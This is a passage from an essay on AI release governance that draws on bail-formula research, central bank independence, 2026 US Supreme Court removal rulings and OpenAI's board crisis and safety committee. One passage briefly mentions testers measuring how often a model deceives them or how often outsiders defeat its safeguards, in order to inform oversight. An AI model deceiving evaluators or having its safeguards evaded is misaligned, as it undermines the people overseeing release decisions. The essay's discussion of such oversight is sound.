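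An AI company deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position to a president considering a first strike, because the model stays unreleased if nobody acts. Requiring both the chief executive and a safety officer to approve the release therefore favours caution. During a training run, or once customers are using the model, the default is to continue, so a safety officer who needs the chief executive's agreement to stop has much less power.

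## Bail decisions: judges compared with formulas

Choosing a good decision-maker, or adding a second one, is worthwhile only if their judgment beats a fixed formula given the same facts, and for many decisions it doesn't. This is probably the strongest argument against delegating to experts. Some of the best evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. A formula is a rule, since somebody fixes it in advance, but its makers usually base it on the outcomes of past cases.

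### Seventy years of comparisons

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people when both have the same information. About 20 studies had compared them by then, and the formula did at least as well in all of them, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

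The oldest of these studies, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928, used a crude formula. Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts left many cases undecided, and Grove and Meehl judge them markedly worse than the formula at predicting who would reoffend.

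Experts don't necessarily predict better than a formula, even when they have more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors and a formula both predicted the grades of new students. The formula used two numbers, an aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had those as well as personality tests, a long questionnaire and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

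In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. By their main count, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8, or 6 per cent. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent accuracy. Other ways of counting raised the experts' share of wins to at most 16 per cent. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

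Recht explains why formulas do so well. Take a group of defendants who look identical in the recorded data, and let q be the share who will miss their court date. A forecaster gives each of them a probability p of missing it. If the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happens (1 for missing court, 0 for appearing), the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast is therefore the group's past rate, provided the future resembles the past.

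Suppose q is 0.2. Forecasting 0.2 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.16. A judge who thinks these defendants differ might forecast 0.4 for half of them and zero for the rest. That lowers the average penalty to 0.12 if the difference is real, but raises it to 0.20 if the judge has imagined it. A judge can beat a good formula only by using information that isn't in the data.

Recht calls this comparison a rigged game, because anyone who agrees to be scored on averages has nearly conceded that statistical methods will do better. This objection seems weak to me when an official makes thousands of similar decisions, because the average then measures how many people the official harms. Recht's other point, that officials may pursue benefits the score doesn't measure, is stronger.

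### The missing outcomes in New York

Comparing judges with bail formulas is difficult because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might jail a young man with a clean record because he was drunk and threatening in court. A formula that used only his record would release him. If researchers predicted his behavior from that of released young men with clean records, they would underestimate his risk and overrate the formula.

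Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem using records of about 750,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on courts assigning cases almost at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while strict judges release 80, of whom 14 miss court. Researchers can have the formula choose the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail, then check the records to see how many of those ten missed court. If six did, the formula would have released 80 people, of whom 12 missed court, two fewer than under the strict judges. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did, because there are no outcomes for the ten people those judges jailed.

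To estimate the effect of using the formula for everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released. In their simulation, the formula could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Violent crime also fell, and the formula could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

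Those figures are for an ideal policy in which the formula decides every case. They also don't imply that every judge is bad at predicting. According to Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan, who also studied New York, estimated that at least 20 per cent of its judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Many of the others may make no such mistakes.

Some formulas also predict poorly. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 variables, predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment behind that comparison and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether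 each prediction was right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, and they never find out whether their predictions about the people they jail were right.

### Judges who overrule the score

Courts usually give the judge a risk score and let the judge overrule it, in the hope that the judge will follow it in ordinary cases and catch its mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest.

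A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a formula set to release the same share of defendants. If a judge released 70 per cent, the formula would release the 70 per cent with the lowest scores. This separates a judge's expertise from their bias, which most studies of delegation struggle to do.

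Overruling the score raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had overruled the score at random.

These results depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without assumptions about that behaviour, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from zero to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to narrow that range, and several versions of their method gave similar answers. The results also held when they counted only missed court dates or only violent crime, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting less accuracy on one kind of misconduct to prevent another.

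The better judges were hard to recognise in advance. They had about as many years of experience as the others. They also overruled the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford to pay, none of which the score included. The weaker judges attached more importance to demographic facts such as race. They also gave too much weight to weak clues, such as an address in another state.

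Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other professions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. In another study, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely than the algorithm recommended. This is evidence for discretion, though closer supervision might reduce reoffending even if the officers were bad at choosing who should get it.

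### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can miss a decisive fact. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so the formula predicts a visit this Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare.

People mistake ordinary cases for exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases, and 2 cases in every 100 contain a rare fact that makes it wrong. A judge spots nine-tenths of these facts and reverses the formula's prediction each time, but also reverses it in some ordinary cases that the judge mistakes for exceptions.

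| Ordinary cases the judge treats as exceptions | Correct predictions per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2 |
| 1% | 79.6 |
| 3% | 78.4 |
| 10% | 74.3 |
| 20% | 68.4 |

The formula alone gets 78.4 right. So even a judge who is excellent at spotting real exceptions does more harm than good if they mistake more than about 3 per cent of ordinary cases for exceptions. This limit falls as real exceptions become rarer.

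Several things lead judges to override a formula. Every defendant has something unusual about them if a judge looks closely enough. Vivid events also affect judgment. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. And a judge who wrongly jails a low-risk defendant gets no evidence of the mistake, because the defendant has no chance to show that they would have returned to court.

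Meehl argued that when an expert insists a case is different, someone should check how often the expert has been right when saying so before. Grove and Meehl add that this takes little extra work, since the expert is already making the predictions and a clerk can count how many were right and wrong.

### What happened when courts adopted scores

The gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated have been hard to obtain in real courts. Kentucky made a risk score mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, hoping to jail fewer people. *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia, found that many judges ignored the recommendations. According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's reform had some effect at first, but more than half of it had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges went back to their old habits. Nobody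 supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that high risk scores led Virginia judges to give longer felony sentences and low scores led them to give shorter ones, but it found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. This leniency may not be a mistake, because many people think the young deserve less punishment, and a score that predicts only reoffending does not account for that view.

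A score can also change a judge's incentives. Albright used a natural experiment in which only some bail judges received recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation is less exposed to blame if the defendant commits a crime. FDA officials, who also fear blame, might benefit from similar protection.

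But the score can also give cover to a judge who uses it selectively. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from the institutions around them. Used this way, a score adds legitimacy to a judge's decision without necessarily making it more accurate. Recht worries that officials who usually defer to a formula lose the expertise they need when it fails.

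### Can a formula judge catastrophic AI risk?

Formulas have done best where there are many similar cases, outcomes that are eventually recorded, a stable relation between the facts and the outcomes, and an agreed aim. Bail mostly meets these conditions. Courts decide millions of cases, it is usually clear whether a released defendant came back to court, and the law in the mid-Atlantic city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Even so, the city had to update its score several times as the population of defendants changed, and it stopped using that version in 2020, when the pandemic ended the interviews that supplied some of the facts.

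A decision about whether an advanced AI model could cause a catastrophe meets almost none of these conditions. As with the shuttle's safe returns, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Even 100 releases without a catastrophe couldn't rule out a 3 per cent risk per release, and they would be even weaker evidence about the next model if it had abilities the others lacked. People also disagree about the aim, including how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk.

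A formula for this decision would therefore use guessed weights. The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks resemble bail scores in form, but they are also guesses, because no one has fitted them to outcomes.

This removes much of the case for the formula, but it doesn't show that experts judge well. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they get feedback on their judgments. Unlike chess players and firefighters, an official judging catastrophic risk has neither regular patterns to learn from nor feedback. The official may still reason well from what is known about a model, but years in the job don't guarantee it. The official's feeling that a particular model is different deserves no more trust than a judge's feeling that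 a particular defendant is.

The final decision also depends on smaller questions that do have recorded answers. Testers can count how often a model finishes a hacking task or deceives them, and how often outsiders get past its safeguards. They repeat these tests thousands of times, so a fixed scoring method will probably do better than an impression from reading transcripts. Someone still has to judge the harder question of how much these results reveal about a catastrophe.

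### Scoring the parts and recording the overrides

Experts can supply the ratings while a formula combines them. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, psychiatrists rated patients on 30 traits, some of them highly subjective, and a scale with fixed weights turned the ratings into a prediction. The scale identified 85 per cent of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff's overall judgment identified 49 per cent. The researcher had set the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. Grove and Meehl report that equal weights often do remarkably well too, which helps when there are too few outcomes to estimate better weights.

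An AI company could ask five reviewers to rate a model separately on questions such as how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, how often it hid what it was doing, and how well the safeguards held. A formula published before the tests would then turn the ratings into a default decision. The formula would treat successive models alike, and a reviewer who wanted a particular outcome would have to defend a specific rating, although nobody could claim that the formula measured the true risk of catastrophe.

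The official in charge could still overrule the default after recording the reason and a forecast that others can check. Before a launch, the official may be tempted to make an exception by arguing that an alarming test result doesn't count, because the test was faulty or the model would never behave that way with real customers. Such arguments are sometimes right. A company could let one official delay a release that the default would allow, but require a second, independent approval to release a model that the default would hold back.

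It will take a long time to learn from records of overrides who is good at them. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 16 per cent of released defendants missed court or were arrested again. At that rate, it takes about 930 released defendants to distinguish a judge who does 2.4 percentage points worse than the score from one who equals it, with the gap at twice its standard error. A busy bail judge will release that many, but an official who decides on four models a year would need more than two centuries to make as many decisions.

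The official can build a record much faster by forecasting smaller events. Before each release, they could state the chance that outsiders will defeat a given safeguard within a month, or that the company will have to withdraw a feature within six months. With 50 such forecasts per model, four models a year would produce 200 forecasts that anyone could score with the squared penalty above. Forecasts about the same model will tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent cases would. Skill at predicting broken safeguards also doesn't prove that someone can predict a catastrophe. Still, a company could use the record to notice an official whose reassuring exceptions keep turning out to be wrong.

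## Removing central bankers and commissioners: how long independence lasts

A record of forecasts helps a company identify officials with poor judgment, but the power to remove them also lets it remove a good official who refuses something at an awkward moment. This problem doesn't arise in Rogoff's model because he assumes that nobody can overrule the governor. In practice, a government that appoints an independent delegate can usually find a way to dismiss them, change the law that protects them or give their work to someone else.

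### Does delegation only move the problem?

The economist Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts penalising a central bank for inflation, as Walsh proposed, "merely relocate" the problem of a government that can't keep a promise of low inflation. Once firms and workers have signed their wage contracts, the government will want the bank to inflate, so it will have the same reason to waive the penalty as it had to break the original promise.

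McCallum also denied that a central bank without a binding commitment must inflate. He argued that the bank can fight recessions without raising average inflation, so one that understands the temptation to inflate can choose not to. If he is right, a good central bank has less need of a binding commitment than economists had supposed, though it still needs protection from the government.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, made the answer depend on how costly it is to undo the appointment. The textbook model from the section on central banks shows how this works. Leave out the shocks and let λ = k = 1, so that a bank with full discretion produces 1 point of inflation. The government announces a contract that would lower inflation by a, and firms and workers then agree on wages. After that, the government can weaken the contract so that it lowers inflation by only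 b, at a cost to itself of c(a − b)². The number c stands for lawsuits, bad headlines and nervous investors. The government's best choice is

b = 2ca/(1 + 2c).

If c is zero, b is zero too. Everyone foresees this, so inflation is 1 point, the same as without delegation. If c is 1, the government keeps two-thirds of whatever it announced. Its best choice is a contract worth 1.2 points, which everyone expects it to cut to 0.8, and inflation is 0.2 points. In general, inflation is 1/(1 + 4c), which falls as c rises but never reaches zero.

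A government that faces the same choice every year may keep its promises to protect its reputation. Jensen's second, less intuitive result is that a cost of undoing the appointment makes this harder. The last column assumes the public trusts the government until it breaks a promise, then distrusts it for a year. It shows how much the government must care about next year, relative to this one, to keep a promise of zero inflation.

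| Cost of weakening the contract (c) | Gain from breaking a trusted promise | Loss from a year of distrust | Weight needed on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.94 |

Making the delegate harder to remove reduces the temptation, but reduces the punishment even more, because distrust does less harm when the contract still restrains inflation. Protecting the delegate therefore helps most when the government's reputation is already poor or its leaders don't expect to be in office next year.

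A later paper, *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, replies that delegation can do more than relocate the problem. If the government announces one incentive scheme and implements a suitably different one, it can reach zero inflation even when it is too impatient to do so without a delegate. The example above allows something similar. With c = 1, a government that announces a contract worth 1.5 points will cut it to 1 point, as everyone expects, and inflation will be zero. The government's loss from making this cut is 0.25 a year, in the units of the table.

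### Measuring how safe a governor is

Nobody can observe c directly. The legal indices described earlier give a rough idea of it, but *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, published by the Mercatus Center, argues that legal independence differs from actual independence and is a poor guide to what central banks do.

In a 1992 study of 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti measured both the legal independence of central banks and how often governors lost or left their jobs. Legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where inflation was higher if governors changed more often. Argentina had the highest turnover, with a new governor about every 13 months. A governor who lasts less than four years will often be gone before the next election, and so has little chance to resist the politicians who win it.

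Turnover has two weaknesses as a measure of independence. A governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades, which makes a submissive bank look independent. High inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, as Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found in 2008, so part of the link between turnover and inflation comes from inflation causing turnover. In one study, Cukierman and Webb counted only governors who left within six months of a change of government, since politics is a more likely reason for those departures.

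Governments can also get the policy they want by threatening a governor without dismissing them. Carola Binder searched analysts' country reports for signs of political pressure on 118 central banks between 2010 and 2018. The pressure was nearly always for looser monetary policy, and higher inflation tended to follow.

Thomas Drechsel used archives to count meetings and calls between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Most contacts are innocent, so Drechsel used Nixon's well-documented campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify political pressure in the data. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by roughly 7 or 8 per cent over the following decade, with no gain in output. One president's behaviour is a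 narrow basis for this estimate. Nixon never had to dismiss the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, so neither an index of legal independence nor a count of turnover would have captured the pressure.

### Turkey's three dismissals

A 2001 law gave Turkey's central bank control of interest rates. Constitutional amendments that took effect in 2018 gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan much wider powers, and he began to appoint the governor by decree. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021.

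The first governor dismissed, Murat Çetinkaya, had kept the main interest rate at 24 per cent, and Erdoğan complained that he did not follow instructions. His successor cut it by more than four percentage points within three weeks. Inflation then fell from nearly 16 per cent in June 2019 to under 9 per cent that October, which would have made the dismissal look like a success in its first few months. Inflation fell mainly because the price jump from a currency crisis a year earlier had dropped out of the annual figure.

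The third dismissal is better evidence. In March 2021 Naci Ağbal raised the rate from 17 to 19 per cent, and Erdoğan removed him two days later. The lira lost as much as 15 per cent of its value when markets reopened, before the new governor had made any decisions. From that September the bank cut its rate repeatedly, to 8.5 per cent in early 2023. Inflation rose from about 16 per cent when Ağbal left to a peak of 85 per cent in October 2022.

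Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but euro area inflation peaked at just under 11 per cent, so energy prices explain only a small part of Turkey's figure. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let new governors raise the interest rate to 50 per cent, but inflation was still about 31 per cent at the end of 2025. After a president dismisses a governor, a new one needs years to persuade people that refusing the president won't lead to another dismissal.

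### The American rulings of 2026

In the United States, courts have mostly decided who can dismiss an independent official. President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members did not exercise the president's own power. For decades, Congress relied on this ruling when it created agencies. It assumed they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

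In 2025 President Trump tested that assumption by firing members of several such agencies. One was Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and regulates their safety. Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, but dismissed him in June 2025 without stating a cause, although the law protected him from removal in the same words that had protected Humphrey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Supreme Court repeatedly let such dismissals stand in emergency rulings, including at the agencies for labour relations, civil service appeals and product safety.

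On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it, so that voters know whom to blame. He also doubted that officials protected from removal are independent, because they often become more subservient to Congress.

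The ruling affects about two dozen other agencies, according to the Inquirer. By the ruling's logic, the president can almost certainly dismiss members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at will too. Congress would face the same obstacle if it set up a commission to license AI models and tried to protect its members from dismissal.

The Supreme Court left the Federal Reserve out of that decision and dealt with it the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Cook denies it. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she challenges the dismissal.

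The law allows a president to remove a Fed governor only "for cause". The majority held that courts can review the president's reasons, that the threshold for cause is "substantial", and that a governor must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Cook had received neither, apart from a post in which Trump demanded that she resign. For the majority, the key question is whether the charge shows that a governor is unfit for the job or merely serves to replace them with someone "more congenial". Counts of turnover miss the pressure that the threat of removal puts on governors. If any misstep could provide a pretext for removal, Roberts wrote, governors would know it, and this would affect how they voted.

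The majority cited history to justify treating the Fed differently. Congress had created a national bank as early as the Revolutionary War, after printing so much money that the currency became nearly worthless. The First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

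The opinion is weakest where it exempts the Fed. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that the early banks were corporations with no power to regulate anybody. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The government had not disputed that the Fed's protection was constitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued more practically for settling the question because doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy, an argument few other regulators could make. The majority also declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy, so Congress probably couldn't protect an AI regulator by housing it there.

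The ruling lets Trump try again to fire Cook if he follows the proper procedure. In August 2026 the White House told her that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a "committee of inquiry", modeled on one that President William Howard Taft used before firing two customs officials. *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft* (Campbell, 2026) describes those firings as the only successful removal of this kind.

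Trump's committee consists of his chief economic adviser and two other people he appointed. Fed Governor Lisa Cook has refused to attend its hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision", ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. The hearing is due on 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026), and the committee may go ahead without her.

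In Jensen's terms, the *Slaughter* ruling removed most of the legal cost of dismissing a commissioner, while the *Cook* ruling confirmed that the cost is high for a Fed governor, though dismissal is still possible. Cook remains in office more than fifteen months after Trump first tried to fire her. How well she is protected depends on how the courts rule if the committee finds against her.

### Ending independence without dismissing anyone

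The history that Roberts relied on also shows that a government can get rid of an independent body without firing anybody, by declining to renew its authority when it expires. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the Second Bank's charter, and he easily won re-election. After that charter expired, the country had no central bank until 1913.

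New appointments are a slower but legal way to change who makes the decisions. Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president who waits for terms to end can normally replace two of the seven in four years, and more if others resign early. Leaving seats empty can stop an agency from working sooner. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

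Congress can also pressure an agency by cutting its budget. In July 2025 it cut the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, by nearly half. The Fed is harder to pressure this way because it sets its own budget and funds it mostly from the interest it earns.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost independence in several of these ways before Hanson's dismissal. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important draft rules to the White House for review. (The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.) In May he told the commission to reorganise and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another order that day let the Department of Energy approve some test reactors without a licence from the commission. Some of these changes may be sensible, since the commission had a reputation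 for slowness. But a law against firing commissioners would not have prevented any of them.

Private organisations have the same weakness. Most of the OpenAI directors who removed the company's chief executive in November 2023 left the board within two weeks. At Anthropic, a trust chooses some of the directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can end the trust.

### The democratic objection

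Thomas argued in the *Cook* case that the Constitution establishes government by the people, whether or not unaccountable officials would manage the economy better. Jackson made a similar argument in 1832 on behalf of "the farmers, mechanics, and laborers". The objection is especially hard to answer for Rogoff's solution, which is to deliberately appoint a governor who cares less about unemployment than the public does. Someone who loses a job because that governor kept interest rates high can't vote the governor out.

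Protection from dismissal also protects people who are bad at the job. Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005) modelled this trade-off for a politician who can hand a task to a technocrat. The technocrat has better incentives in some respects because they face no election, but they may turn out to be incompetent while on a long contract. This suggests allowing removal for proven incompetence but not for an unwelcome decision. Laws on dismissal for cause try to do roughly this, but a government can usually describe an unwelcome decision as incompetence.

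The usual reply is that an elected body can set the aim while others choose the means, as Debelle and Fischer recommended for central banks. Britain adopted this division in a 1998 law. In *The fallacies of central bank independence*, Forder (2022) places the law at the end of "an extraordinarily rapid global revolution" in economic policymaking. The government sets the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. In extreme circumstances the government can set interest rates itself for a limited time, but it must do so openly and get Parliament's approval.

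This answers the objection fairly well when the aim is a number anyone can check, but less well when the aim is vague or conflicts with another. A legislature could tell an AI regulator to prevent catastrophes without unduly delaying useful models, but the regulator would then have to decide how much delay is undue. That is a value judgment, much like the FDA's when it weighs the risk of approving bad drugs against the risk of rejecting good ones. The legislature could reduce the regulator's freedom by stating how much worse one error is than the other, but legislators seldom want to publicly endorse such figures.

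A second reply is that independence need not be permanent. The majority in the *Cook* case held that any change to the Fed's protection must come from Congress. Voters can still end the Fed's independence, but they have to persuade both houses to pass a law, which takes much longer than it takes a president to send a dismissal letter. If the minister in the flood plain example needed a year to remove the stern delegate, the flood would be over before the minister could order levees to be built.

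Delaying an official's removal protects their independence only if the delay outlasts the pressure to override them. The pressure of an election or a product launch passes, but other pressures last for years. Wood (2006) argues that a central bank can be independent of its government only if the government is independent of the bank. From 1694 to 1815 Britain was always either at war or preparing for one, and a government that needs the bank's money has a strong reason not to let it refuse. An AI company that needs each new model to pay for the next is in much the same position with its safety officials, and requiring a year's notice before it can remove them may not be enough.

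## OpenAI: a nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its decisions from commercial pressure by giving control to directors who had no duty to make money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019, when it needed more money than donors would give, it created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay staff in equity. OpenAI capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and any profit beyond the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

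The nonprofit's board had full formal authority over the subsidiary. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The board chose its own members, so investors could not vote anyone out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a board seat.

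### November 2023

By that autumn the board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI.

On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) and told the public little else. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

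On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, and talks began. He went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and that night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research team.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, and two new directors joined D'Angelo.

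The new board hired a law firm to review the dismissal. The review concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI published only a summary. The finding is plausible, since the directors themselves had complained about the chief executive's candour. But a board that depends on him for information can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe him. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were rising. NeuronFeed reports that the directors' concerns included Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India before an internal safety board had evaluated it.

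The directors had every legal power they needed. Hart and Moore's definition of ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset helps to explain why that wasn't enough. The board could lock the staff out of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft already had a licence to most of the technology and supplied the computers that ran it. If Microsoft had also hired the staff, it could have rebuilt much of the company, and the board would have controlled what was left. Threats to resign are usually weak because people need their salaries. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff removed most of the financial cost of resigning, while staying under the old board risked a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

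The episode is weaker evidence about a safety veto. The board never told employees that a particular model was dangerous, so nobody knows how many would have signed the letter if it had. Dismissing a popular chief executive also provokes people more than postponing a launch, which leaves everyone in their job.

### The agreement of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26 per cent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and let it proceed after OpenAI made several commitments.

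Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

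That clause removes a bias towards profit but doesn't create one towards caution. A useful model doesn't benefit humanity until people can use it, so a director could follow the clause faithfully and still favour a quick release.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This lets the committee act when a threshold is too loose or doesn't cover the danger in question. The memorandum doesn't give it the power to release a model that the thresholds would hold back.

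OpenAI created this committee in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and another senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, resigned. Altman was one of its first members (Fortune, 2024). According to The Verge, by that September he had left and the committee had gained the power to delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had (Fortune, 2025).

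The agreements did make that authority harder to take away. Ending the memorandum requires the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its control over the company's directors. The committee's own powers are less protected. The Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to them, but the attorney general has no express veto and would presumably have to argue in court that the change broke the agreement.

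### Who decides on a release

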